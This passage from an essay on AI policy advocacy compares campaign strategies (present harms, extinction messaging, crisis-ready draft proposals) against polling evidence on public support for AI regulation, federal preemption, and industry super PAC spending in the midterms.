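In Diffusion's Californian survey, about 70% of adults want strong laws, a figure obtained by multiplying each segment's size by the share of its members who want such laws and adding the results. Nearly 23 of those 70 points come from Market Optimists and Hopeful Regulators, who are mostly excited about AI. A campaign against AI as such could therefore easily offend segments that provide about a third of the support for strong laws.

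Defenders of the strategy reply that few people seem to have become accelerationists out of annoyance, and that campaigners can choose which complaints to encourage. The first point is probably right, but people can stop supporting a safety bill without becoming accelerationists. The second is sound, and it implies campaigning against particular practices and projects instead of against AI in general.

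### Preparing for the moment when opinion changes

The fifth strategy is to draft proposals now and wait for an event that makes them politically possible. Its supporters assume that opinion, or at least politicians' attention, can change abruptly and that the opportunity will be brief. *You, yes you, need a February 2020 checklist for AI policy* argues that officials have no time to think in a crisis and fall back on what somebody has already worked out. After the 11 September 2001 attacks, the American government turned existing reports on intelligence reform into law, but it also settled on Iraq as an enemy. In 2008 Ben Bernanke could draw on years of research into financial panics.

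The practical advice is for every AI policy organisation to write a detailed plan for each of the one to three crises it thinks most likely, and to update it twice a year. Some organisations reportedly found such plans very helpful after the Hugging Face incident. Chatham House suggests an international version, in which governments settle the scope and main obligations of an agreement in advance in a "zero draft". The precedent is the 2016 Kigali Amendment to the agreement that protects the ozone layer. Governments could adopt the amendment relatively quickly because a draft already existed.

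Elmore (2025), in *The myth of AI “warning shots” as cavalry*, argues against hoping that a smaller disaster will persuade the public in place of campaigning: "Regulation cannot be written in blood alone." Elmore expects most such events to end in confusion if it isn't clear that AI caused the harm, and people to worry less the next time because they have heard it before. An event persuades only people who already understand what it is evidence of. In August, participants in the Engagious groups had to be told about the Hugging Face incident before it could alarm them.

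This is a good objection to waiting, but not to drafting proposals now. Transformer's *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren’t interested* recommends making what progress is possible now, preparing for a time when the world is more worried, and arguing for the concerns that would bring that about. A harder problem is that a crisis can also help bad proposals. *We should prepare a playbook for the day after a warning* warns that governments would restrict the release of AI models but let companies continue to train them. Commenters disagreed about whether that would be harmful, since restrictions on release would also reduce investment. If campaigners can't settle this in advance, they are unlikely to do so in the first days of a crisis. They could also declare a crisis too early and have less credibility when a real one comes.

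The opportunity may already have come. In September, Lehane (2026) announced in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that OpenAI wants mandatory national safety requirements for the few companies at the frontier. OpenAI also endorsed state bills, including some it had not supported before, and said it reconsidered because of the recent jump in AI capabilities. Overall public concern about AI has hardly changed since 2023, so a company's position can apparently change faster than its customers' opinions.

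### How industry and its allies read the same polls

Companies that oppose strict rules tend to dispute what kind of regulation the public wants, and rarely deny that it wants some. *National Tracking Poll* (2025), from the technology industry association TechNet, found that 75% of 1,978 registered voters want a single national policy on AI development and 69% are concerned that other countries are moving faster. Two months later, the AI Policy Institute's *New Polling* (2026) reported 81% support for guardrails in battleground seats.

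The two results are compatible. If both samples held similar opinions, at least 56% of voters would want both a single national policy and guardrails. Supporters and opponents of state laws can each cite these voters as support, because "a single national policy" could impose strict rules or almost none. The main dispute is over preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws. CNBC reports that the rival AI super PAC networks both accept some guardrails and protection for children, and differ most over preemption. Toscano and Stone, conservative critics of preemption, note that Republican leaders twice failed to attach it to bills that Congress had to pass. To find out what voters want, a pollster would have to ask whether states should lose their laws even if Congress puts nothing in their place.

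People can also find arguments about innovation persuasive and still support regulation. CISSM's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025), from the University of Maryland, found that respondents were receptive to the claim that regulation may harm innovation. Majorities of both parties still favoured all five regulatory proposals in the survey. Industry campaigners and their opponents could each accurately quote the finding that supports their side.

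Some industry leaders treat their unpopularity as a communication problem. Axios reports that Altman complained of "fear-based marketing" after Dario Amodei of Anthropic warned of a serious employment crisis. Newcomer's *US public opinion is shifting hard* reports that industry leaders worry they have described AI in the wrong way. This reading assumes that many survey answers are loosely held and that a more hopeful message would change them. It has some support. In a March 2026 survey by Blue Rose Research, 57% thought AI was moving too fast, but 44% were optimistic about its future development and 41% were pessimistic.

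But people may not believe a more optimistic picture of AI. Engagious also tested an optimistic script on its focus groups, and participants did not believe many of its claims about health, food production and the economy, or accept AI as an "infinitely patient tutor" for children. Concern has also persisted since 2023, which suggests that it is more than a reaction to the latest message.

Both sides also interpret the midterms in their own favour. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) describes how super PACs counted easy races as victories, although most of their money in competitive races went to losing candidates. Public First called the outcome "a crushing blow to the AI industry’s anti-regulatory efforts" (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). The industry groups' behaviour before the election may be more revealing than either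 account. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that they were changing tactics in response to a backlash from both parties, which they would have had little reason to do if they thought voters' opinions were empty.

### Strategies that work on more than one reading

The table compares how well each strategy would work under the three readings of public opinion.

| Strategy | People differ mainly in how concerned they are | People hold different packages of views | Many answers are loosely held |
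|---|---|---|---|
| Start with present harms | Works well, because concern spreads | Works bill by bill | Gains may fade quickly |
| Speak plainly about extinction | Works, but other messages motivate more people | Reaches a minority | Works if trusted leaders repeat it |
| Avoid building a movement | Wastes potential pressure | Works through narrow groups | Leaves support easy to undo |
| Use hostility as a brake | Works, but can't pass a law | Works, and groups needn't agree | Works where views are firm, as on data centres |
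| Prepare proposals for an event | Works if concern rises | Works if the drafters know who will back each part | Works if they explain the event first |

Preparation depends least on which reading is right. Drafting a bill takes few resources and offends nobody, but the bill still needs votes to pass. Starting with present harms works under two of the three readings, provided that campaigners don't mistake agreement on a slogan for agreement on licences. The brake can work under all three, but it mainly stops construction, so it is a poor substitute for rules on the models themselves.

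Plain speaking and Leicht's approach depend more on the audience. Talking about extinction can mobilise the whole public only if people respond to it more than message tests suggest. But it can also be used to explain to an official why a law should cover frontier models, and that use doesn't depend on how public opinion is structured. Leicht's approach is strongest if people hold different packages of views, because narrow groups then represent real constituencies. It is weakest if support is soft, because an opponent could change people's minds while nobody was organising them.

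These strategies can be combined, but not always by the same organisation. A group that tells officials about extinction and tells residents only about electricity bills will look dishonest when somebody compares the two messages. It could avoid this by telling both audiences the same story in a different order, as the Engagious script did. Separate groups with separate aims could also cooperate on particular laws. Before they do, they should ask one sample of voters about every proposed law they are considering and count how many people support each combination of proposals.
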